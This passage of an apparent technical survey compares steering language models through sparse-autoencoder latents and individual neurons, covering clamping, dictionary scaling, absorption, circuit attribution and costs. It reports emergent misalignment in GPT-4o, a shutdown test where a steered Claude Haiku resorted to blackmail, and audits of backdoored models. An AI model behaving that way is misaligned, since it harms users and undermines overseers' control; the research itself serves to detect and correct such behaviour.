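To steer Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. They fixed ("clamped") one latent at a chosen strength c and added the error back unchanged. The other latents cancel out, so the result is

new x = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the example, latent 3 has a strength of 4.8. Clamping it to 0 subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.12, 0.16). Clamping it to 12 adds 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (7.32, 9.76).

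Adding the error back lets the rest of the model use its own activations rather than an approximation. However, no latent can control the part of a behaviour that lies in the error.

Zeroing a latent, like zeroing a neuron, changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive. Clamping a latent to a high value has its largest effect on those tokens, so clamping works more like an ordinary steering vector. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token.

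### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer that had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. Some latents stopped firing during training, so the team regularly reset these "dead" latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. More powerful dictionary-learning algorithms exist, but the team worried that these algorithms might find features the model itself could not use.

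Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Anthropic did not disclose its number of parameters. They used the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute, and using it helps with features spread over several earlier layers. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

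| Latents | Dead | Working latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest of the three dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working latents. All three explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token.

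Clamping a single latent could greatly change the model's behaviour. When the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was clamped to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In another test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. When they clamped a latent for internal conflict to twice its normal maximum, the model output the word and explained that it couldn't forget things.

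These are selected demonstrations, not success rates. They usually required strengths that the latents never reached on ordinary text, and extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, produced nonsense. Templeton and colleagues suspect such high strengths were needed because related latents normally fire together and the experiments changed only one at a time. If so, a single latent has the same weakness as one neuron from a large group.

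### Larger models need larger dictionaries

An OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error if the number of active latents stays fixed. Enlarging the dictionary also reduces the error more slowly in larger models. For GPT-4, the paper fits the error of an SAE with n latents, k of them active, as

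error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 64 active latents and a dictionary of one million, the first part of the error is about 0.13 and the second about 0.19. Halving the first part would take a dictionary about 37 times larger. The second part doesn't depend on dictionary size, so more than half of the error would remain however many latents the SAE had. Activating more latents per token would reduce the second part, but only slowly.

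Finding rare concepts also takes a lot of computation. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A dictionary had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every N training tokens, where N was the dictionary's number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working latents for the same chance, and probably a proportional increase in training data. Templeton and colleagues think finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

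An engineer needs only the features behind the unwanted behaviour, though, not every feature. Insults are common in text, so even a modest dictionary should have latents for them. Several broader latents can also together identify a rare concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Such combinations are less useful for suppression, because zeroing either latent would also affect many other cities or the rest of the state.

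It's also unclear whether frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's matters, since the two datasets were very similar for Claude. A dictionary's latents can respond to kinds of input that were missing from its training data. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on images of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images, and it also fired on descriptions in other languages. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs further on the models' own replies to users.

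Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's public set of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest is smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama that McKenzie and colleagues steered, but five sizes from one family make a better test of scale. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have one with a million. With 256,000 latents for each of its 62 layers, the 27-billion-parameter model has about 16 million for the residual stream alone, twelve times its number of neurons.

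These widths are the same at all five sizes. If the larger models represent more features, their dictionaries will miss more of them or combine more into each latent. A difference in steering between the smallest and largest Gemma could therefore come from the dictionary instead of the model.

Some dictionaries are harder to scale than others. A cross-layer transcoder is a dictionary that approximates the computation of the MLP blocks instead of reconstructing activations. Each of its latents can add to the outputs of several layers, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but they trained these transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters.

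The DeepMind team has also given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The technical paper still describes practical uses for SAEs, such as investigating strange behaviour, but notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

### Latents that split and latents with holes

Of the three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting. Zeroing one of the eleven would leave the other ten active.

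Splitting is a manageable problem for control because the new latents have similar directions and related meanings, so an engineer can find and change them as a group. According to Cammarata's theory, neurons may split in a similar way as models grow, but the engineer can't control that splitting. With an SAE, the engineer can choose a small dictionary for a broad behaviour and a large one for a narrow behaviour, even in the same model.

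Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes it in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent fired on "short" and also encoded its first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Both features are present whenever "short" occurs, so using a separate latent for each gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of only √2 ≈ 1.41. The SAE therefore learns a combined latent for "short" and switches off the general "starts with S" latent whenever "short" appears. In a toy experiment with four features, the SAE recovered them perfectly when they occurred independently,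 but developed the same kind of gap when one feature occurred only together with another.

In Gemma-2-2B, the "short" latent has a component along the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much to that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from the "short" latent, zeroing the latent no longer had much effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

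Absorption could leave seemingly arbitrary gaps in control. An engineer might zero a latent for insults and find that one common insult still gets through because it has its own latent. Zeroing that second latent would also remove everything else it represents.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not get rid of it. Most of their work was on Gemma-2-2B, so the results provide little evidence about whether absorption gets worse in larger models.

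The main proposed remedy is Matryoshka training, which requires the first few thousand latents to rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. A general latent in the first group therefore can't rely on a "short" latent in a later one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says this training helps to "resolve flaws", but the technical paper lists whether it solves splitting as an open question. Engineers could also find the tokens that a latent misses by using a linear probe, a classifier that uses the whole residual stream. Such a probe recognised first letters better than any of the SAE latents that Chanin and colleagues tested.

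### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge latents as Bills and colleagues judged neurons, by how well a short description predicts when each one fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights.

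A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain words marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the marks matched where each latent was active. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and the SAEs' reconstruction scores were similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was clear in the smallest model but narrowed as the models got larger, which is a problem for using these scores to show that dictionaries work at scale.

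One possible explanation is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "Tuesday" always enters it as the same vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "Tuesday". That latent is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the descriptions of the latents did little better than chance.

The same experiments also provide the best defence of SAEs. Latents in the later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas those in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on the scores than on the dictionaries. They also matter less for control, because engineers can test latents by steering with them, and a network with random weights writes gibberish and so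 has no behaviour to steer.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

The most detailed test of steering in a large commercial model comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, a phenomenon where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it malicious in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that caused this change.

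Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens, using the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions, and select the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
2. Add each latent's direction to the original model's residual stream, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activations, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
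3. For each of these, find the greatest strength that makes no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents with the largest effect.
4. Subtract these directions in the misaligned models to see whether they behave better.

Measuring steering strength relative to the activations and setting a limit on incoherence avoid some of the differences in strength that make other steering studies hard to compare.

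The strongest latent fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. It separates these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. Adding this "toxic persona" latent made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

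Strengthening a good latent worked better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most during the harmful training. The latent with the largest drop seems to represent the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Adding its direction back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other latents that restored good behaviour made the answers less coherent.

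Selecting latents by their change in activation can miss the ones that matter most, because a latent may become more active without causing the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much less likely a bad answer would become if a latent's direction returned to its average level:

attribution ≈ −(g · d)((x − x̄) · d)

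Here g is the slope of the loss on that answer with respect to the activations x, x̄ is their average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. If g · d is −0.2 and the activations are 3 units above average along d, the attribution is 0.6, so removing the excess should raise the loss on the bad answer by about 0.6. CANS estimates each neuron's effect in much the same way, but compares with zero instead of the average.

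The team computed this for bad and good answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference. This set contained more latents that could steer the model than the set of 100 whose activation had changed most. One "provocative" latent raised misalignment by 53 percentage points in a model that had shown none. It was also the strongest latent for making a model validate users' beliefs when it shouldn't, raising that rate by 40 points. A latent with such broad effects is useful for control but may change behaviour that an engineer wants to keep, such as writing a heated political speech on request.

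In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single latent produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models with a single latent brought them nearly back to normal. This is strong evidence that the OpenAI results are not specific to GPT-4o or to one SAE.

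The OpenAI experiments were an easy case, however. The researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, it was common and easy to grade, and it came from brief extra training. They also used the same 44 questions to choose the latents and to measure their effect. When they ranked the latents on the harmful training examples instead, the toxic persona latent still came 58th out of 2.1 million, so they might have found it without the test questions. But it was not very active in models that became mildly misaligned after training on human-written text, so it does not account for every kind of misalignment.

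The limit on incoherence is also only a weak check for side effects, since a model can still write fluently after becoming worse at arithmetic. OpenAI calls adding a single vector something of a "blunt instrument" compared with retraining. Retraining also needed little data, as 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

### Readable latents that do not steer

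Anthropic has investigated why latents that look almost identical can have different effects. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents from a cross-layer transcoder that both fire on the word "green" and promote words related to green. They asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other, which was active on the same token, had no effect.

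The results differed because the two latents affect different later latents, so each can steer the model on different questions. The latent that changed the answer connects to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to latents for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the team asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

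To test whether these connections help predict steering, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group using different information about them. The score below is 0 if it always ranked the right latent first and 1 if it always ranked it last, and random guessing would average 0.5.

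| Information about each latent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and its downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on the text that activates a latent, which is the usual basis for describing it, were barely better than guessing. Adding information about downstream latents helped, but the predictions were still poor. The test used only ten groups, all deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary latent fails to steer. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

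The same caution applies to neurons, since an automated description of when the "John" neuron fires also failed to mention the word it promotes.

Goel and colleagues also compared several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the latents had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and strengthening that latent made the model resort to blackmail. Strengthening the others did not, but an engineer relying on the latents' usual descriptions could easily have chosen one of those to monitor.

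## Neurons and learned dictionaries compared on the same tasks

If a latent's description can mislead an engineer as badly as a neuron's, a dictionary needs some other advantage to be worth the extra work, such as capturing a behaviour in fewer units. Earlier comparisons suggested that dictionaries do this, but Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons represented neurons unfairly, and report that neurons match SAE latents on a grammar task in Llama-3.1-8B.

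### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A circuit is the set of units and connections that produces a behaviour on a task. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuits behind subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" (followed by "are") to "The secretaries near the cars" (followed by "have"). Each sentence has a partner whose subject differs in grammatical number, such as "The parent" (followed by "is"). The team used 300 pairs of each kind to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

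The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To remove a unit, the team sets it to its average over the data. Two ratios then grade a circuit:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

completeness = (m with only the circuit removed − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

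Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 when every unit is at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If removing the circuit gives 1.2, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness.

Completeness matters more for control, because suppressing a behaviour means switching off its neurons while the rest of the model keeps running. If other neurons could produce the behaviour instead, as the close substitutes for hallucination neurons might, the completeness score would stay well above zero.

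### Ranking millions of candidates

A circuit in this study counts the same neuron at two different words as two units. A five-word sentence therefore has about 2.3 million candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, too many to remove one at a time. Attribution estimates the effect of each from a slope:

attribution = (v − v′) × slope of m with respect to v

Here v and v′ are the neuron's activations on the sentence and on its partner sentence. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the slope is 0.1, it accounts for roughly (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2 of m.

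The slope can change between v′ and v, so a common method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and the estimates can still be noisy in deep models. They got better results from RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model, where each nonlinear step is replaced with multiplication by the constant that gives the same output on that sentence. For example, Swish turns a gate score of 3 into 2.86, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.95.

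Gated neurons need one more correction. With a gate score of 3 and an input score of 2, the activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. Both scores depend on the residual stream, so if the stream grows by 1%, the activation in the simplified copy grows by about 2%. Multiplying the slope by the input would credit the neuron's inputs with 11.4, twice the activation. RelP halves the slope wherever two such scores are multiplied, so the credits add up to 5.7.

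The team then tested the neurons with the highest attributions in the real model, so a poor estimate would result in a poor circuit.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. That is about one in 11,000 of the candidates in a five-word sentence. The number of distinct neurons is smaller, since some are counted at several words.

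The team compared these circuits with circuits made of SAE latents, using public dictionaries with eight times as many latents per layer as the residual stream has entries. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than the latent circuits. RelP closed the gap because it helped neurons a good deal and latents only a little or not at all. If anything, the comparison favoured the dictionaries, because a circuit of latents could include the SAE's leftover error as a single unit, which can contain thousands of numbers that the dictionary failed to explain.

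Neurons looked much worse in earlier studies because those studies used the entries of the MLP block's output instead of its hidden units. Circuits built from output entries had to be about 100 times larger. Each output entry is a sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer, so setting one entry to its average removes only a small part of each neuron's contribution. Attribution scores for hidden units also vary more and have more extreme values, so a few units account for more of the total. The high-scoring hidden units are spread over the model's depth, while the high-scoring output entries cluster in the last two layers.

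The result held when the team gave the attribution method single sentences instead of pairs, and when it set removed neurons to zero instead of their averages. It is less certain how much RelP itself contributes. On a separate benchmark that tests attribution on larger parts of a model, such as whole attention heads, RelP had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the version of integrated gradients used for the grammar task and 0.74 for random selection. However, a simple one-slope estimate also reached 0.08.

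Near-zero completeness is better than the hallucination studies achieved, probably in part because of how the neurons were selected. An L1 penalty drops one of two neurons that carry the same signal, whereas attribution scores each neuron separately and keeps both. The task is also easier, because the model has to choose between two forms of one verb and the test sentences follow the same patterns as the ones used to find the circuit. An engineer controlling free text would not know in advance which neurons to change at which words.

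The selected neurons also respond to more than English grammar. One fires on plural nouns in several languages, including Russian. Arora and colleagues did not measure how removing the circuit affects other tasks, so using these 200 neurons to control verb agreement may also change other behaviour.

Some of the automated descriptions would have led an engineer away from the relevant neurons. For one of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject noun, the positive pole's description mentions production processes in chemistry, and the negative pole's lists French verb forms such as "pourrait" ("could"). Although the second description hints at verbs, someone searching for English plurals would probably have missed both.

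### The same test at 2 and 9 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues repeated the grammar test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the smaller model, circuits made of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than those made of output entries, and close in size to those made of SAE latents. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents per layer did not make the SAE circuits noticeably smaller. The larger model showed the same pattern.

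This is the only direct comparison of neurons and latents here that covers two sizes of one model family. It shows that neurons do not fall behind dictionaries between 2 and 9 billion parameters, on a skill that even very small models learn. It provides little evidence on whether the number of neurons grows with model size, because the team compared neurons with latents within each model and did not set out to measure a trend. It also does not include the larger models, where the worry about neurons is greatest.

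Arora and colleagues suggest that newer model designs may favour neurons. Gated MLP blocks may let a model store more features while keeping few neurons active, and mixture-of-experts models limit the number of active neurons by design. If so, a large model's design would matter more than its size. However, the study covers only dense models.

### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement involves no reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had already used cross-layer transcoders to trace the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in another model. Arora's team looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

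For the Dallas question, after the team excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 remained with an attribution of at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those from Anthropic's study, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and with 257 neurons to choose from, some would probably have fitted by chance.

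The steering test is better evidence. The team multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top answer. Steering changed the answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

The team then took one neuron from the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, and varied its factor from 0 to 2 on 50 such questions. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" in the Dallas question.

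That seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Both findings can hold if the neuron controls what kind of answer the model gives. "Texas" is the wrong kind of answer, but the model may still store the fact that Austin is the capital. A behaviour such as refusing or complying may also depend on a choice between kinds of answer, in which case changing a few neurons would be more likely to alter it than to alter stored facts.

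Neither steering test included random neurons as a baseline or measured side effects. For each group, the team reported one factor chosen from the whole range, so the results show that at least one factor works, but not that every reasonable factor would.

A circuit that can be steered may still be hard to interpret. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and then removed connections between them. The circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They list the number of neurons as a limitation because nobody can interpret a full circuit by hand.

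### A neuron's output vector as a steering vector

Attribution starts from examples of the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap tried to choose neurons in open-weight models without such examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate a neuron most, its automated description, and the words that its output vector promotes according to the J-lens. Shone and Dunlap then used the neuron's output vector as a steering vector.

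This differs from scaling the neuron, as the toy layer from the first section shows. Neuron 3 has the output vector (2, 1), and its activation is 1 on the angry token and 0 on the harmless one.

| Intervention | Added on the angry token | Added on the harmless token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (4, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Zero neuron 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Subtract neuron 3's output vector everywhere | (2, 3) | (−2, 1) |

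Like any steering vector, the output vector also changes the harmless token. But it can introduce a behaviour on text where the neuron doesn't fire, whereas scaling the neuron's activation would leave it at zero.

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do, even though nobody trained the vectors for this purpose. The result supports the view that individual neurons write useful directions into the residual stream, and it fits CANS's advantage over contrastive activation addition. It is weaker evidence about suppressing a behaviour by zeroing neurons, because one neuron's direction can be good for producing insults even if many other neurons also produce them.

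Choosing neurons without labels also avoids accidental matches with labelled answers, which become more common in larger models, but a chosen neuron's description can still be wrong.

Larger models have more output vectors to choose from, even relative to the width of the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 112 neurons for every entry of its residual stream, the 70-billion-parameter model has 280, and the 405-billion-parameter model has about 410. The increase comes from the extra layers. If output vectors keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer, as the companion study found, an engineer with a larger model is more likely to find one that points in the desired direction.

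Neurons did less well as detectors. They generally recognised harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is to be expected, since a classifier learns from the labels where the experimenter draws the line between harmful and harmless, while a neuron's boundary is whatever helped the model predict text. A neuron for explosives might fire on both bomb-making instructions and a history of mining. The boundary matters less for steering, because the engineer uses the neuron's output and ignores when it fires.

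### Auditing finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also compared the same neurons before and after finetuning, using models deliberately trained to have hidden problems: backdoors (bad behaviour that a trigger sets off), emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the team built methods that find these behaviours from the weights. Finetuning appeared to reuse functions the neurons already had, which agrees with the evidence that H-neurons exist before instruction tuning.

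OpenAI had studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with SAE latents, so neurons and SAE latents have now both proved useful on the same problem. The studies used different models and tests, so their results do not show which is more useful.

A second audit tested methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Neuron-level control may also hide knowledge without removing it. For example, zeroing 1% of Qwen3-4B's neurons made it fail nearly every programming problem, but a low score cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible.

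### Prompts and finetuning set a higher bar

Matching trained methods means more if those methods work well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several trained methods, including SAEs, supervised steering vectors and linear probes, on the same tests in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered the models best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. The benchmark did not include individual neurons.

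The May 2026 reply *Steering LLMs?* is subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". It applied AxBench's ratings to text from steered versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, at two layers and with labels from several Stack Exchange forums. One model is limited evidence, but the disagreement makes it unsafe to treat the poor result in AxBench as a fixed limit of SAEs.

The choice of latent could easily account for a large difference. Anthropic's experiment with similar-looking latents showed that the text that activates a latent is a poor guide to its effect when steered. A benchmark that picks latents by descriptions of that text therefore tests the descriptions as much as the dictionary. Shone and Dunlap looked at the words each neuron promotes as well as the text that activates it, and a fair comparison between neurons and latents would do the same for latents.

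Prompting is a hard baseline to beat, but internal control can still be useful. A user may write a prompt to override the developer's instructions, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave those instructions out. In both cases, a change to the neurons' output weights stays in the model. The relevant test would compare how well the methods hold up against people trying to defeat them, which a benchmark of cooperative requests does not measure.

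AxBench does not test neurons, so it cannot show whether they improve or worsen relative to dictionaries as models grow. Its two model sizes, 2 and 9 billion parameters, are also too close together to show a trend.

### One direction, four tasks

All steering that adds a vector relies on the assumption that more of the same vector produces more of the same behaviour. Hewitt's vector with four different effects is a counterexample, and his pair of vectors shows that the combined effect of two vectors is not always the sum of their separate effects.

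For example, suppose an experimenter adds a direction at strength s, and two neurons in a later layer both respond to it. Neuron A has activation ReLU(s − 1) and makes the text sadder. Neuron B has activation ReLU(s − 3), pushes the text towards French, and cancels three units of sadness for every unit of its activation.

| Strength | Neuron A | Neuron B | Push towards sadness | Push towards French |
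| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 |

Raising the strength from 2 to 4 replaces a sad text with a French one. Real models have thousands of neurons in every later layer, with many thresholds like this one.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until the model produces the desired outputs, with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions too much. One objection is that such vectors are artificial, because a search through thousands of dimensions can find directions the model would never use by itself. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and SAE directions are no more natural, and that vectors trained by gradient descent tend to steer better and do less damage to the text.

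The objection still partly applies to neurons. The model adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream at a strength that depends on the activation, and the later layers have learned to handle the strengths that occur in training. Halving an activation usually stays within that range, but tripling it, or adding the output vector at a large fixed strength, may not. Gemma-3-4B's reaction to pushback first rose and then fell as Gao and colleagues amplified its H-neurons, which could be a mild case of the same problem.

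Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist but not that they are common, and he accepts that some directions may behave in the simple way. A comparison of neurons and dictionaries at one strength can favour either by accident, so experimenters should measure the behaviour and the side effects at every strength they intend to use. An engineer who combines ten neurons or ten latents should also test the combination, because it may fail even if each unit passed its own test.

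### The price of each method

If neurons and latents perform about equally well, the compute and storage that an SAE needs become a strong argument for using neurons. Training takes the most compute, and OpenAI used 136 billion tokens for the single layer of GPT-4o that it studied. SAEs also need a lot of storage. A dictionary eight times as wide as the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 latents, each with an encoder vector and a direction that contain 4,096 numbers apiece. That makes about 268 million numbers for one layer and 8.6 billion for all 32 layers, more than the model contains.

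| Method | What has to be trained | Examples of the behaviour | Extra storage for Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Nothing | None | The prompt |
| Scaled neurons | Nothing | None to a few hundred | None, if the factors go into the weights |
| Difference vector | Nothing, only averages | Contrasting sets | 4,096 numbers |
| SAE latents | A dictionary | None to train it, some to find or test latents | 268 million numbers per layer |
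| Finetuning | The model | A training set | Up to a full copy of the model |

For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, a dictionary of the same relative width would have 4.3 billion parameters per layer and 541 billion in all. Total dictionary size therefore grows only slightly faster than the model, if eight times the layer's width is still enough. It may not be, because OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. An engineer who needs a dictionary for only one layer has to train a small fraction of these parameters, but must first know which layer to use.

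Working with neurons also takes some compute. For the descriptions that Arora and colleagues used, one language model wrote 20 candidates and a second picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Doing this for both poles of every neuron would take about 18 million candidates in Llama-3.1-8B and about 268 million in the 405-billion-parameter model. Attribution avoids most of this work, because only the few hundred neurons it selects need descriptions. But it requires a backward pass through the whole model, and Arora and colleagues say that their code uses the hardware inefficiently.

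When a developer finetunes an existing model, much of this work may carry over. Gao and colleagues' classifiers worked on models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, and OpenAI's dictionary, trained on GPT-4o before its chat training, still contained latents that controlled the later versions. A model trained from scratch has new neurons, so the developer has to make every list, vector and dictionary again. Using neurons or difference vectors, the developer has to repeat the search for each behaviour they want to control. An SAE requires training a new dictionary before the search can begin, although one dictionary can then serve for many behaviours.
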